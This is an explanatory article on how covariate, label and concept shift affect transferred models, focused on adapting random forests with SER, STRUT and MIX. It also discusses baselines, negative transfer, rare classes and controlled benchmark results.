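# How the kind of distribution shift affects the error of transferred models

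## What is transferred, and what can change between source and target?

In machine learning, transfer learning means reusing a model on data that differs from the data it was trained on. Standard training methods assume that the training examples and later examples come from the same probability distribution. When the distributions differ, the model's error usually rises. The size of the increase, and how much of it a small set of new examples can reverse, depend on what has changed and how the model is adapted.

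In *Learn on Source, Refine on Target*, Segev, Harel and colleagues (2015) worked with a company that had built an online bank fraud detector from the transactions of several banks. New client banks differed from these in their transaction protocols, their customers and the frauds they suffered. The company could not pool all the data and retrain, because regulations and secrecy requirements barred it from giving its data to clients and barred many clients from giving theirs to the company. It could still transfer the trained model.

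### Model transfer

Segev and colleagues describe a domain as a feature space, a label space and a probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. A model is trained on the source domain and must then work on the target domain, which has the same features and labels. The model's risk is its expected loss on target examples. With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. Model transfer means using a trained source model and a small labelled target sample to produce a model with low target risk, without access to the source data.

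*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) instead defines a domain as a distribution over inputs and a labelling function f that assigns each input a label. When labels are partly random, f(x) is the probability that x is positive. For two-class problems, this pair carries the same information as P(x, y) and makes it easier to say whether the input distribution or the labelling function has changed.

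Several related problems allow the learner different data. Ben-David and colleagues study a spam filter that a new user corrects by marking a few messages. Their learner minimises a weighted sum of the error on old and new messages, so it needs the source data. Reusing source examples in this way is called instance transfer. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, also keep the source data but use only unlabelled target inputs. Another variant gives the learner neither source data nor target labels. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020) contrasts that variant with "hypothesis transfer learning", which is another name for model transfer.

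Giving up the source data may not be a severe handicap. Segev and colleagues compared their combined method, MIX (a vote over trees adapted in two different ways), with four instance-transfer methods. MIX beat two of them and showed no statistically significant difference from the other two. Model transfer has also become common. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes foundation models as pretrained once at large scale and then adapted to many downstream tasks, through fine-tuning and other methods. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model on a few hundred labelled examples, without its pretraining data, is doing model transfer.

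Segev and colleagues transfer random forests. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with one threshold ("is the amount above 500?"), until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Training picks the tests greedily, from the top down, so that each one separates the labels as well as possible. With numeric features, the tests divide the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Isolating an interval on a line takes two thresholds, and isolating a box inside a cube takes six. Single trees overfit easily, so a forest grows many of them (50 in most of these experiments), considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and takes a majority vote. Trees suit model transfer because one can edit them locally, since a new threshold deep in a tree affects only the inputs that reach it.

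### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and keeps the other fixed. Covariate shift changes P(x) and keeps P(y|x). Label shift, also called prior probability shift, changes P(y) and keeps P(x|y). Concept shift changes P(y|x).

Suppose, for example, that a bank's only feature is whether a transaction is foreign or domestic, and the source model flags every foreign transaction as fraud. The counts are invented and given per 1,000 transactions, with those in the second row rounded.

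| | Foreign: fraud / honest | Domestic: fraud / honest | Error of the source rule | Lowest error of any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source bank | 90 / 45 | 10 / 855 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Covariate shift | 180 / 90 | 8 / 722 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Label shift | 18 / 49 | 2 / 931 | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Concept shift | 10 / 125 | 90 / 775 | 21.5% | 10.0% |

Under covariate shift, the new bank has twice as many foreign transactions, each as likely to be fraudulent as before. The error nearly doubles, but the source rule is still the best one. Under label shift, fraud falls from 10% to 2% of transactions, while nine frauds in ten are still foreign. The source rule's error drops slightly, but most of the transactions it flags are now legitimate, and flagging nothing would produce fewer errors. Under concept shift, the share of foreign transactions and the total amount of fraud stay the same, but the fraudsters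 have moved to domestic accounts. A change in error alone is therefore weak evidence of which kind of shift caused it.

A model needs no correction under covariate shift only if it can express the true P(y|x), as Amos Storkey explains in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama et al., eds., 2009). For example, a straight line fitted to curved data is a compromise over the whole source region. If the target covers only one end of the curve, a line refitted there does better, even though P(y|x) is the same in both.

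These terms are used less consistently than the table suggests. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) ties them to causal direction. It allows covariate shift only where the inputs determine the label, as in card fraud, and label shift only where the label determines the inputs, as a disease determines its symptoms. Under that scheme, the third row of the table could not describe a fraud problem, though the arithmetic is the same regardless of causal direction.

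In problems like fraud, they also reserved the term "concept shift" for cases where P(x) stays fixed. They set aside cases where P(x) and P(y|x) both change, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) saw no reason to think such cases are rare, since moving every data point in the same direction is enough to produce one. They used "concept shift" for any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) changes, which is the more practical definition.

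A shift can also belong to more than one category. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that one change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate and label shift, and adds a condition to keep them apart. For example, when labels are noise-free, if one class becomes more common but the distribution of x within each class stays the same, P(x) changes while the label of every x does not. When the classes overlap, as in the toy bank, label shift also changes P(y|x) and so counts as concept shift in the wide sense. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under that paper's assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Target labels help a great deal with this, and Storkey argues that even a few of them carry a large amount of information about what has shifted.

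### Support, and what a map on the inputs does

A shift can change how likely the source's inputs are, and it can also introduce inputs that the source never produced. The support of a distribution is the region where its density is above zero. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists four relations between the source and target supports: they match, the source's is wider, the target's is wider, or they partly overlap. The last two cases are hard because the target then includes inputs outside the source's support.

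Importance weighting, a standard remedy for shift, weights each source example by p_target/p_source and trains on the reweighted data. Fang and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss equals the true target loss in the first two cases and is strictly lower in the other two, because reweighting cannot add examples that the source never contained.

They define support over pairs (x, y), not over inputs alone, so concept shift can put target examples outside the source's support. Suppose the input distribution stays the same, but the labels in one region change from negative in the source to positive in the target, with no label noise. The source has plenty of inputs from that region, but all of them are labelled negative. Positive examples from that region therefore have zero density in the source, and reweighting fails on them just as it fails on unseen inputs.

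Courty and colleagues model drift as a transformation T of the input space. For example, a sensor might start to read 0.1 too low. Each input moves but keeps its label, so f_T(T(x)) = f_S(x), where f_S and f_T are the source and target labelling functions. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with positives between 0.4 and 0.7. After the drift, the inputs run from −0.1 to 0.9 and the positives from 0.3 to 0.6. P(x) has changed, and the supports only partly overlap. P(y|x) has also changed, because a reading of 0.35 used to be negative and is now positive. Storkey calls this domain shift, and one of his examples is the same scene photographed with two cameras that render brightness differently.

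If the map T shifts only a feature that the label doesn't depend on, P(y|x) stays the same and the result is covariate shift. This is a special case, and Courty and colleagues expect drift in real applications to change both P(x) and P(y|x).

One can also apply the same translation to the labelled region alone. The inputs remain uniform from 0 to 1, so P(x) does not change, but the positives move to between 0.3 and 0.6. This is pure concept shift. Segev and colleagues built their synthetic benchmark this way, drawing the inputs uniformly from a cube in both domains and changing only the labelling rule.

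The two constructions are easy to confuse because a sketch of the positive region looks the same in both, but only one of the shifts can be detected without target labels. When the inputs move along with the region, readings below zero start to appear in the unlabelled target data. When only the region moves, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so a learner needs target labels to detect the shift.

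### Three errors and a baseline

Saying that a shift "degraded" a model by ten points means little without a baseline. Three error rates can be measured on the target. The source-only error is the source model's error before adaptation, the target-only error is the error of a model trained from scratch on the small target sample, and the transferred error is the source model's error after adaptation.

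A transferred model can do better than one trained from scratch on the target data and still do worse than the unchanged source model. In one experiment, Segev and colleagues trained on handwritten digits blurred by averaging each 4×4 block of pixels, then moved to the sharp originals. With their smallest target sample, the 1% setting, the error was 32.7% for the source-only model, 54.2% for the target-only model and 38.5% for the model transferred with MIX. Transfer therefore lowered the error by almost 16 points compared with training from scratch, but raised it by almost 6 points compared with using the source model unchanged.

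In another experiment, the source digits had inverted colours, and a forest trained only on them had an error of 98.7% on normal digits. In the 5% setting, a forest trained from scratch had an error of 28.2%. STRUT, which keeps the structure of the source trees and refits their thresholds, had an error of 21.2%. SER, which regrows and prunes the branches of the source trees, had an error of 36.5%, about 62 points below the source-only error but still worse than training from scratch.

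Negative transfer occurs when using the source model gives a higher target error than training without it. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) describes it informally, as source knowledge lowering performance in the target domain. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018), Wang, Dai and colleagues measure it by running the same algorithm with and without the source, then subtracting the target risk without the source from the target risk with it. A positive difference means negative transfer. They argue that comparing against the best target-only algorithm would be misleading, because the difference might then come from the change of algorithm.

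They also observe that whether transfer helps depends on the number of target labels, since more labels improve the target-only model. On the blurred digits, as the target sample grew from 1% to 5% to 10%, STRUT's error fell from 48.2% to 28.3% to 22.9%, while the target-only error fell from 54.2% to 28.2% to 20.5%. Transfer therefore gave a clear gain at 1%, made almost no difference at 5%, and was negative at 10%.

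### The disagreement region

In one clean case the source-only error needs no experiment. Assume that labels are noise-free in both domains and that the source model is perfect, so that it equals f_S wherever the target can produce inputs. Call the set of inputs where f_S and f_T differ the disagreement region, D. The model errs on a target input exactly when that input lies in D. Therefore

source-only error = P_T(D),

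the probability that the target distribution gives to D. If the source labels a region A positive and the target labels a region B positive, D consists of the points in one region but not both, and

P_T(D) = P_T(A) + P_T(B) − 2P_T(A ∩ B).

For the intervals above this is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, an error of 20%.

The identity agrees with the first theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the average difference between the two labelling functions. If the model makes no errors on the source and the inputs are unchanged, the first two terms are zero and the third equals P_T(D), so the bound is exact.

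If target labels flip at random, even a model that matches the underlying rule everywhere makes errors. An imperfect source model can raise or lower the error by at most the probability that it differs from f_S on target inputs. f_S must also be well defined on the target's inputs, which is doubtful when the source contains only colour-inverted digits. This last problem does not arise when source and target inputs are both uniform over the same cube, and the source-only error is then a volume that one can calculate geometrically.

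Two disagreement regions of the same size can lead to different transferred errors, because one can be much harder to correct than the other. A tree that has learned the interval from 0.4 to 0.7 needs only to move its two thresholds down by 0.1 to fit the shifted target. If the target had instead kept the interval and flipped the labels on ten separate strips, each 0.02 wide and clear of the old thresholds, the source-only error would again be 20%. But the tree would then need twenty new thresholds and enough target labels to find every strip.

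## How can a trained forest be adapted with a few target examples?

Relabeling the leaves is the smallest change one can make to a trained decision tree. Each leaf takes the majority label of the target examples that reach it.

Relabelling the leaves is often not enough. In the source tree for the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, the root sends inputs below 0.4 to a negative leaf and the rest to a second node, which sends inputs below 0.7 to a positive leaf and the others to a negative one. If the positives move to between 0.3 and 0.6, most target examples below 0.4 are still negative, most of those between 0.4 and 0.7 are still positive, and all of those above 0.7 are still negative. Relabelling therefore changes no leaf, and the error stays at 20%.

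To do better, an algorithm has to add thresholds or move the old ones. Segev and colleagues designed SER to add thresholds and STRUT to move existing ones. Both adapt each tree separately, so the work is easy to split across processors.

### SER: growing and pruning branches

SER first routes the target examples to the leaves, as relabelling does, then grows a new tree at each leaf from the examples that reached it. In the interval example, the leaf for inputs below 0.4 receives some positives between 0.3 and 0.4, so it grows a split at 0.3. The leaf for 0.4 to 0.7 grows a split at 0.6. The third leaf receives only negatives and stays as it is.

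SER then works upwards from the leaves to the root. At each internal node, it compares how many errors the subtree below and a single leaf with the majority label would make on the target examples that reach the node. If the leaf would make fewer errors, SER replaces the subtree with it.

Taken literally, this test would never prune anything. Once every leaf predicts the majority label of its target examples, a split never increases the number of errors on those examples, so a single leaf can never make fewer errors than the subtree it replaces. To prune anything, the test must either favour the leaf in ties or penalise a subtree for its size. If ties favour the leaf, SER removes subtrees that make no fewer errors on the target sample than a single leaf would.

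The order of growing and pruning matters. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a rule, a list of conditions joined by "and". Suppose a source tree tests the amount first and contains the rule "above 500 and foreign means fraud". Growing can specialise the rule's conditions to "above 500 and foreign and at night", and pruning can generalise them to "above 500". When growing comes first, every rule in the final tree is a specialisation or a generalisation of some rule in the source tree, because any later cut falls either within the new growth or above it.

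If SER pruned first, it could shorten the rule to "above 500" and then grow it into "above 500 and from a new account", which neither implies the old rule nor follows from it. Segev and colleagues therefore describe growing before pruning as a kind of regularisation, because it keeps the adapted tree close to the source tree. This restraint is loose, since a rule can still grow very long or shrink to nothing.

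SER cannot move an existing threshold. In the interval example it ends with splits at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, although 0.4 and 0.7 no longer mark a change in label. Pruning cannot remove these two splits without also losing the useful splits underneath, because it removes whole subtrees.

The leftover splits also divide the target sample into smaller groups. SER can correct the strip between 0.3 and 0.4, or the one between 0.6 and 0.7, only if a target example falls inside it. With 20 target examples drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the strips is empty, in which case SER leaves the old mistake there.

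### STRUT: keeping the structure and refitting the thresholds

Segev and colleagues motivate STRUT with the example of two large banks, one in the United States and one in India. The size of a customer's typical transaction should help detect fraud at both, but the amount that counts as suspicious will differ. STRUT therefore discards every numeric threshold but keeps the feature that each node tests.

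STRUT works from the root downwards. At each node, it uses the target examples that reach the node to choose a new threshold, splits those examples between the left and right children, and repeats the process at each child. If no target example reaches a node, STRUT deletes the subtree below it. At the end, each leaf takes the majority label of its target examples.

The usual way to choose a threshold is by information gain, the amount by which a split reduces the average entropy of the labels. Entropy is zero when all labels agree and highest when they are evenly mixed. Relying on information gain is risky with few examples. It also ignores the rest of the tree, which was built with each node handling a particular part of the task. STRUT therefore adds a measure of whether a new split serves the same function as the old one.

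Let Q_L and Q_R be the label distributions of the source examples to the left and right of the old threshold. A candidate threshold τ splits the target examples S at the node into S_L and S_R, with label distributions Q′_L and Q′_R. The divergence gain of τ is

DG(τ) = 1 − (|S_L|/|S|) · JSD(Q′_L, Q_L) − (|S_R|/|S|) · JSD(Q′_R, Q_R).

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are:

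JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)), summed over the labels y.

With base-2 logarithms, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. A divergence gain of 1 therefore means that both sides of the new split have exactly the same label proportions as in the source. Computing the gain requires the transferred model to store the two source label distributions at every node, but not the source data.

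STRUT selects the threshold with the highest divergence gain among those where information gain has a local maximum. Segev and colleagues use two one-dimensional examples, both with inputs distributed uniformly from 0 to 1, to show that neither criterion is enough alone.

The first is the interval that moves from (0.4, 0.7) to (0.3, 0.6). On the target, information gain is 0.28 bits for a threshold of 0.6 and 0.19 bits for 0.3, so information gain alone sets the root's threshold to 0.6. The root's left child is a leaf that now receives every input below 0.6. Half of these inputs are positive, so the leaf misclassifies half of them whichever label it takes. The right child receives only negatives. The total error is 30%, compared with 20% for the unadapted tree.

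Divergence gain detects the mismatch. In the source, all examples to the left of the root split were negative, and half of those to the right were positive. A threshold of 0.6 reverses this pattern and scores 0.69. A threshold of 0.3 scores 0.997 because it gives a result close to the source split, with all examples on the left negative and three-sevenths of those on the right positive. With 0.3 at the root, the only remaining local maximum for the second node is 0.6, and the resulting tree is correct everywhere.

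The full algorithm also tries each node with Q_L and Q_R exchanged. If the exchanged version scores higher, STRUT swaps the node's two subtrees as well as changing the threshold. The swap is meant for features whose meaning reverses, such as pixel brightness when an image's colours are inverted. It also applies here, because the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 is the mirror image of the one from 0.4 to 0.7. With the sides exchanged, a threshold of 0.6 gets a perfect score of 1, narrowly higher than without the exchange. STRUT would therefore build the mirrored tree, which also makes no errors.

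In the second example, the source is negative from 0.5 to 0.75 and the target is negative from 0.6 to 0.85, with both positive elsewhere. The source root splits at 0.5, with only positives on the left and an even mix on the right. The same split gives the same proportions on the target, so its divergence gain is exactly 1, even though the target's label does not change at 0.5. Selecting by divergence gain alone therefore keeps the root at 0.5. The second node then moves to 0.85, and the tree predicts negative for everything between 0.5 and 0.85. The predictions from 0.5 to 0.6 are wrong, an error of 10%. Restricting the candidates to local maxima of information gain rules out 0.5, because every local maximum lies where the label changes. The root then moves to 0.6 and the second node to 0.85, which reduces the error to zero.

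Those calculations assume unlimited target data. In a sample of a few dozen examples with noisy labels, information gain can have local maxima where the labels of two neighbouring examples differ only by chance, so the restriction rules out much less.

STRUT also cannot add a split or change the feature that a split uses, so it could not correct the ten flipped strips in the earlier example. SER could grow the missing splits wherever it had target examples. If the label starts to depend on a feature that the source tree never tests, STRUT cannot use that feature.

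### MIX: letting both kinds of tree vote

SER and STRUT suit different changes, and a user may not know which change has occurred. Segev and colleagues therefore also combined all the trees from both adapted forests into one majority vote, called MIX. With 50 source trees, MIX has 100 trees, twice as many as either adapted forest. To check whether the extra trees explained its results, they reran SER and STRUT with 100 trees each and saw no significant improvement.

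The MIX vote can stay accurate even when half of its trees are poor. Suppose that on some input all 50 STRUT trees are right, but 30 of the 50 SER trees are wrong. SER alone would give the wrong label, but MIX gives the right one by 70 votes to 30. This works as long as the weaker forest's trees are divided. If all 50 SER trees give the same wrong label, one STRUT tree with that label is enough to make MIX wrong.

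Segev and colleagues studied the effect on a synthetic task in which the source is an even mixture of two boxes and the target is one of the two. The forests' errors were 7.7% for STRUT, 6.6% for SER and 5.5% for MIX. Individual trees did much worse, with an average error, called the Gibbs risk, of 17% for STRUT and 15% for SER. A majority vote can be wrong only where at least half of the trees are wrong, so its error is at most twice the Gibbs risk. The resulting bounds of 34% for STRUT and 30% for SER are far above the measured errors.

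A tighter bound is available if the errors of any two trees have zero or negative covariance. Let R be the Gibbs risk and n the number of trees. On a random target input, the share of trees that are wrong has mean R and, under this assumption, a variance of at most 1/(4n). The majority errs only when the share reaches one half, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of that to

1 / (n(1 − 2R)²).

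Doubling the number of trees, n, halves the bound. Segev and colleagues report bounds of 14% for STRUT, 13% for SER and 7% for MIX, which match this formula with 16 trees each for STRUT and SER and 32 for MIX.

The assumption is hard to believe, however, because it implies that the error of any forest falls to zero as trees are added, and the error of real forests levels off well before that. Trees trained on the same source data and adapted to the same small target sample tend to fail on the same inputs, especially near the surface of the box. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, adding trees reduces the variance of the vote only to about ρ times that of a single tree.

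MIX can plausibly lower ρ. SER changes the size of a tree and keeps its upper thresholds, while STRUT keeps its shape and moves the thresholds, so the two versions of a tree should make different mistakes. The measurements support this, since two randomly drawn trees disagreed much more often in MIX than in the SER or STRUT forest alone.

### When one class is rare

Both algorithms take their leaf labels from the target sample, which is risky when the class of interest hardly appears in it. Atiq's *Elderly monitoring using decision trees under domain shifts and computational resource constraints* describes such a case. A flooring company wanted to detect falls in nursing homes from pressure sensors under the floor. The source data came from simulated events, and falls are extremely rare in real rooms.

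If 1% of target events are falls, a random sample of 100 labelled events contains no falls 37% of the time. In that case, every leaf that receives an example takes the label "no fall", and the adapted forest loses most or all of the source model's ability to detect falls. Segev and colleagues avoided this by sampling each class in proportion, which requires already having found some examples of the rare class.

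STRUT can also replace a good threshold when only the class proportions change, because divergence gain is higher when each side of a split keeps its source class proportions. Suppose half of the source events are falls, and a threshold puts 90% of the falls on its right and 90% of the other events on its left. If a pure label shift cuts falls to 1% of events, the threshold still separates the classes as well as before. But falls now make up about 8% of the right side instead of 90%, and the threshold's divergence gain is 0.90. A threshold so extreme that nearly every event lands on the left scores 0.97. If the sample has a local maximum of information gain there, STRUT will replace the original threshold with the extreme one, even though the original needed no correction.

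Atiq examined how class imbalance harms the existing tree-transfer methods and developed a forest method that is more robust to it. Minvielle, in *Classification d'événements à partir de capteurs sols*, also adapted the earlier methods to rare falls and tested the adapted versions on several datasets. The two presented this work with other colleagues in *Transfer Learning on Decision Tree with Class Imbalance* (2019). The Python library ADAPT now includes SER, STRUT, plain relabelling and several variants for imbalanced targets.

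Adapted trees can miss more of a rare class than a tree trained only on the small target sample. In an independent test, *Geometric Heuristics for Transfer Learning in Decision Trees* (Chaubal, Rzepecki and colleagues, 2021) ran the original SER and STRUT code on single trees and measured recall, the share of actual positives that a model finds. In data from real minefields, where about 7% of the target examples were mines, the target-only tree found 25.9% of them, SER 23.7% and STRUT 22.1%. On one set of network faults, with 6% positives, STRUT's recall was 36.1%, against 67.4% for the target-only tree and 73.1% for SER. But STRUT does not always do worse on a rare class. On two of the other network datasets, it found slightly more faults than the target-only tree.

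Chaubal and colleagues proposed a procedure that can follow any of these methods. The positive leaves of a tree are boxes, and the procedure pushes the sides of each box outwards in steps of 1% of its width, as long as the box's precision (the share of positives among the target examples inside it) stays within a tenth of its starting value. Finding the best such expansion is NP-hard, so they use a fast heuristic. On the minefields, it raised SER's recall from 23.7% to 34.8% but lowered its precision by 6.2 points. The procedure can only enlarge positive regions, so it suits cases where a missed positive is worse than a false alarm.

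### Adding a correction to the source forest

Segev and colleagues gave no guarantee of how quickly the error of SER or STRUT falls as the number of target examples grows, and called this an open problem. Li and Paul (2025), in *Transfer Learning with Distance Covariance for Random Forest*, derived such a guarantee for a different method, which leaves the source forest unchanged.

Li and Paul study regression, where the output is a number. The source forest first predicts the output for each target example. A second forest then learns the residuals, the differences between the true outputs and these predictions. The final prediction is the sum of the two forests' outputs. The second forest can be shallow if the source and target functions differ in a simple way. Li and Paul assume that the difference f_T − f_S depends on only l of the d features. To find those features, they set aside part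 of the target sample and measure how strongly each feature is related to the residuals. They use distance covariance, a statistic that also detects non-linear dependence. The second forest then splits more often on the features with high distance covariance.

The proof covers centred random forests, a simplified kind in which each tree picks a feature at random and always splits at the midpoint. It also assumes smooth functions and inputs uniform on a cube in both domains, so the shift is purely a concept shift. Ignoring logarithms and some smaller corrections, the bound on the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

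n_T^(−1/l) with transfer, and n_T^(−1/d) with target data alone,

where n_T is the number of target examples. Halving the bound takes about 2^l times as many target examples with transfer and 2^d times as many without. For a difference in one feature out of three, that means twice as many instead of eight times.

A sufficient condition for the fast rate is that n_S^(1/d) be at least of the order of n_T, where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples and d is the number of features. Meeting this condition takes a very large source sample, roughly 260,000 examples for 3 features and 64 target examples. Li and Paul's simulations used 50 features, 500 target examples and 20,000 source examples, which is far too few to meet it. Transfer still beat target-only training in every setting they tried, so the method worked far outside the conditions under which the theory explains its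 success. Between 5 and 15 features differed between the domains, and the advantage of transfer shrank as that number grew.

The theory and STRUT also differ in how they measure the size of a change. Suppose a box in a cube moves along only one axis. STRUT has to correct the thresholds of a single feature. But the labels change only for inputs that also lie within the box's range on the other two axes, so the difference f_T − f_S depends on all three features, and l = d. This is the most complex a difference can be under Li and Paul's assumption, and their bound gives no faster rate than training on the target alone.

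## How much error is left after adaptation to each controlled shift?

In an appendix, Segev and colleagues measured how well SER, STRUT and MIX adapt to eleven simple changes to a labelled region in a cube. The inputs have three numeric features between 0 and 1 and are distributed uniformly over the cube in both domains. In most tasks the source's positive region is a "standard random box", which has sides parallel to the axes and fills 25% of the cube. A known transformation turns the source's labelling rule into the target's.

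In each trial, Segev and colleagues trained a forest on 320 source examples, adapted it with the three methods using 64 target examples, and tested the results on 10,000 random target points. They ran 1,000 trials of each task and averaged the errors. The percentages below come from their 2015 preprint, which became a journal article in 2017.

| Task | How the target differs from the source | STRUT | SER | MIX |
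|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | The source is a 50-50 mixture of two boxes, and the target is one of them | 7.7 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Inversion | The labels inside and outside the box trade places | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Translation ("moving source") | The box moves a random distance along each axis but stays inside the cube | 6.1 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| Expanding | The box doubles in volume | 10.7 | 15.4 | 10.6 |
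| Shrinking | The box halves in volume | 7.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Axis swap | Two of the box's three axes, picked at random, trade places | 9.0 | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| Noisy target | The box stays put, but each target label flips with probability 0.25 | 23.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Noisy source | The box stays put, but each source label flips with probability 0.25 | 18.8 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotation | The box turns by a random angle about a random axis | 19.2 | 13.4 | 16.3 |
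| Fish-eye | Each point of the box moves towards one corner of the cube, by an amount that depends on its direction | 18.5 | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| Refined sine | A wavy boundary between the classes changes its height and wavelength | 13.3 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

The sine task is the only one without a box. In the source, a point is positive if its third feature x₂ is greater than 0.5 + 0.05 sin(4π(x₀ + x₁)), so the boundary is a flat surface with a slight ripple. In the target, the ripple's height is a random number between 0 and 0.5 instead of 0.05, and its wavelength along x₀ + x₁ is a random number between 0.25 and 0.5 instead of 0.5.

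Every task is a concept shift because P(x) never changes. This includes expanding and shrinking, which describe the box of positives, not the support of the inputs.

SER has a lower error than STRUT in seven tasks. STRUT does better on translation, expansion, the axis swap and the sine boundary. The widest gaps are in the two noise tasks, where STRUT's error is 8.5 and 12.2 points higher than SER's. Chaubal and colleagues report the same weakness in their work on network faults, describing STRUT as highly sensitive to a change in noise level between source and target.

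The smallest gaps are best treated as ties. STRUT and SER differ by about 0.1 points on inversion, as do STRUT and MIX on expansion and the axis swap. Segev and colleagues give no standard errors for these tasks, but if the error of a single trial had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average over 1,000 trials would also be about 0.1 points.

MIX is never the worst of the three. On translation and both noise tasks, it comes second, and its error is much closer to the lower of the other two errors than to their average. Segev and colleagues say this holds whenever MIX comes second, but its error is exactly the average on rotation and the sine boundary, within 0.1 points of the average on the fish-eye task, and closer to the average than to SER's 3.7% on shrinking.

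### The missing baselines

The table has no source-only or target-only column, so we can't use these errors to rank the shifts by difficulty or to conclude that rotation is about three times as hard for STRUT as translation.

Segev and colleagues did report both baselines for their other datasets, and one of those datasets shows how much the baselines matter. The task was to transfer between recognising handwritten 6s and 9s, which are roughly 6s turned upside down. MIX had an error of 3.8%, far below the source-only error of 19.9% but above the 3.0% error of a forest trained from scratch on the target sample.

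An independent test of the same algorithms gave similar results. In *Questioning Domain Adaptation in Myoelectric Hand Prostheses Control*, Marano, Brambilla and colleagues (2021) used forests to recognise hand movements from the electrical signals of forearm muscles, in both amputees and people with intact limbs. They trained source forests on other people's signals and adapted them to a new user with SER, STRUT and MIX, using one to four repetitions of each movement. None of the three methods gave an appreciable improvement over a forest trained on the new user alone. Transfer also did not help when the source data came from the same person's earlier recording sessions. Without the target-only forest for comparison, readers could easily have mistaken the adapted forests' accuracy for successful transfer.

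For the cube, two reference errors follow from the task definitions alone. The first is the error from always guessing the more common label. The second is the source-only error of a perfect source model, which equals the probability of the disagreement region, P_T(D).

| Task | Positives in the target | Error of a constant guess | Source-only error of a perfect source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 25% | 25% | 25% minus the overlap of the boxes |
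| Inversion | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Translation | 25% | 25% | 50% minus twice the overlap |
| Expanding | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Shrinking | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Axis swap | 25% | 25% | 50% minus twice the overlap |
| Noisy target | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Noisy source | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Rotation | at most 25% | at most 25% | at most 50% |
| Fish-eye | about 13%, or 25% | about 13%, or 25% | depends on the box |
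| Refined sine | about 50% | about 50% | about 16% |

The rows for expanding and shrinking assume that the smaller box lies inside the larger one. The disagreement region is then the part of the larger box outside the smaller one. It covers 50 − 25 = 25% of the cube after expansion and 25 − 12.5 = 12.5% after shrinking. The percentages in the rotation row are upper limits because part of the box may rotate outside the cube.

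Several other rows need some interpretation. The printed definition of inversion makes a target point positive if its coordinates lie outside the box's range "i = 0, 1, 2", which could mean on any axis or on all three. If it meant all three, the positives would be small blocks in the corners of the cube, with a combined volume of at most 5.1%. Always guessing negative would then beat all three adapted forests, whose errors are about 6%. "Any axis" is much more plausible. It makes everything outside the old box positive, so a perfect source model gets every label wrong.

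If a quarter of the noisy target's test labels had been flipped at random, no rule could have had an expected error below 25%. All three forests had lower errors than that, so the test labels must have been free of noise. A perfect source model would therefore make no errors on either noise task. Both tasks are still concept shifts, because P(y|x) changes, but the best rule is the same in both domains.

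The fish-eye results are harder to reconcile with the task's description. The map appears to divide each point's distance from the corner by the longest distance that the cube allows in that direction. This squeezes the cube into one eighth of a ball, which has 52% of the cube's volume, so an average box would shrink from 25% of the cube to about 13%. If the inputs stayed uniform, a forest that labelled everything negative would have an error of about 13%. The adapted forests had errors of 17.3% to 18.5%, and it would be odd for forests with 64 labelled target examples to do worse than that. Perhaps the inputs moved along with the box, which would keep the positives at 25%. In that case P(x) changed in this one task, contrary to the stated protocol.

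### How the baseline changes the order of difficulty

All three methods leave more error after expansion than after shrinking, and SER leaves four times as much. But the baseline errors are also higher after expansion, twice as high for an unadapted model and four times as high for a constant guess. Dividing the remaining error by each baseline therefore changes how the two shifts compare.

| Method | Remaining error, expanding / shrinking | As a share of the source-only error | As a share of a constant guess's error |
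|---|---|---|---|
| STRUT | 10.7% / 7.1% | 43% / 57% | 21% / 57% |
| SER | 15.4% / 3.7% | 62% / 30% | 31% / 30% |
| MIX | 10.6% / 4.9% | 42% / 39% | 21% / 39% |

Under both baselines, STRUT removes a smaller share of the error after shrinking than after expansion, which reverses the order. For MIX, the two tasks are about equally hard relative to the unadapted model, but shrinking is harder relative to a constant guess. For SER, expansion is still much harder than shrinking relative to the unadapted model, but the difference almost disappears relative to a constant guess.

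The right ordering depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to adapt a model that is already running needs the source-only error. The constant guess is more useful for checking whether a model has learned anything, especially when one class is rare. If every mistake does the same amount of harm, the raw error may matter most.

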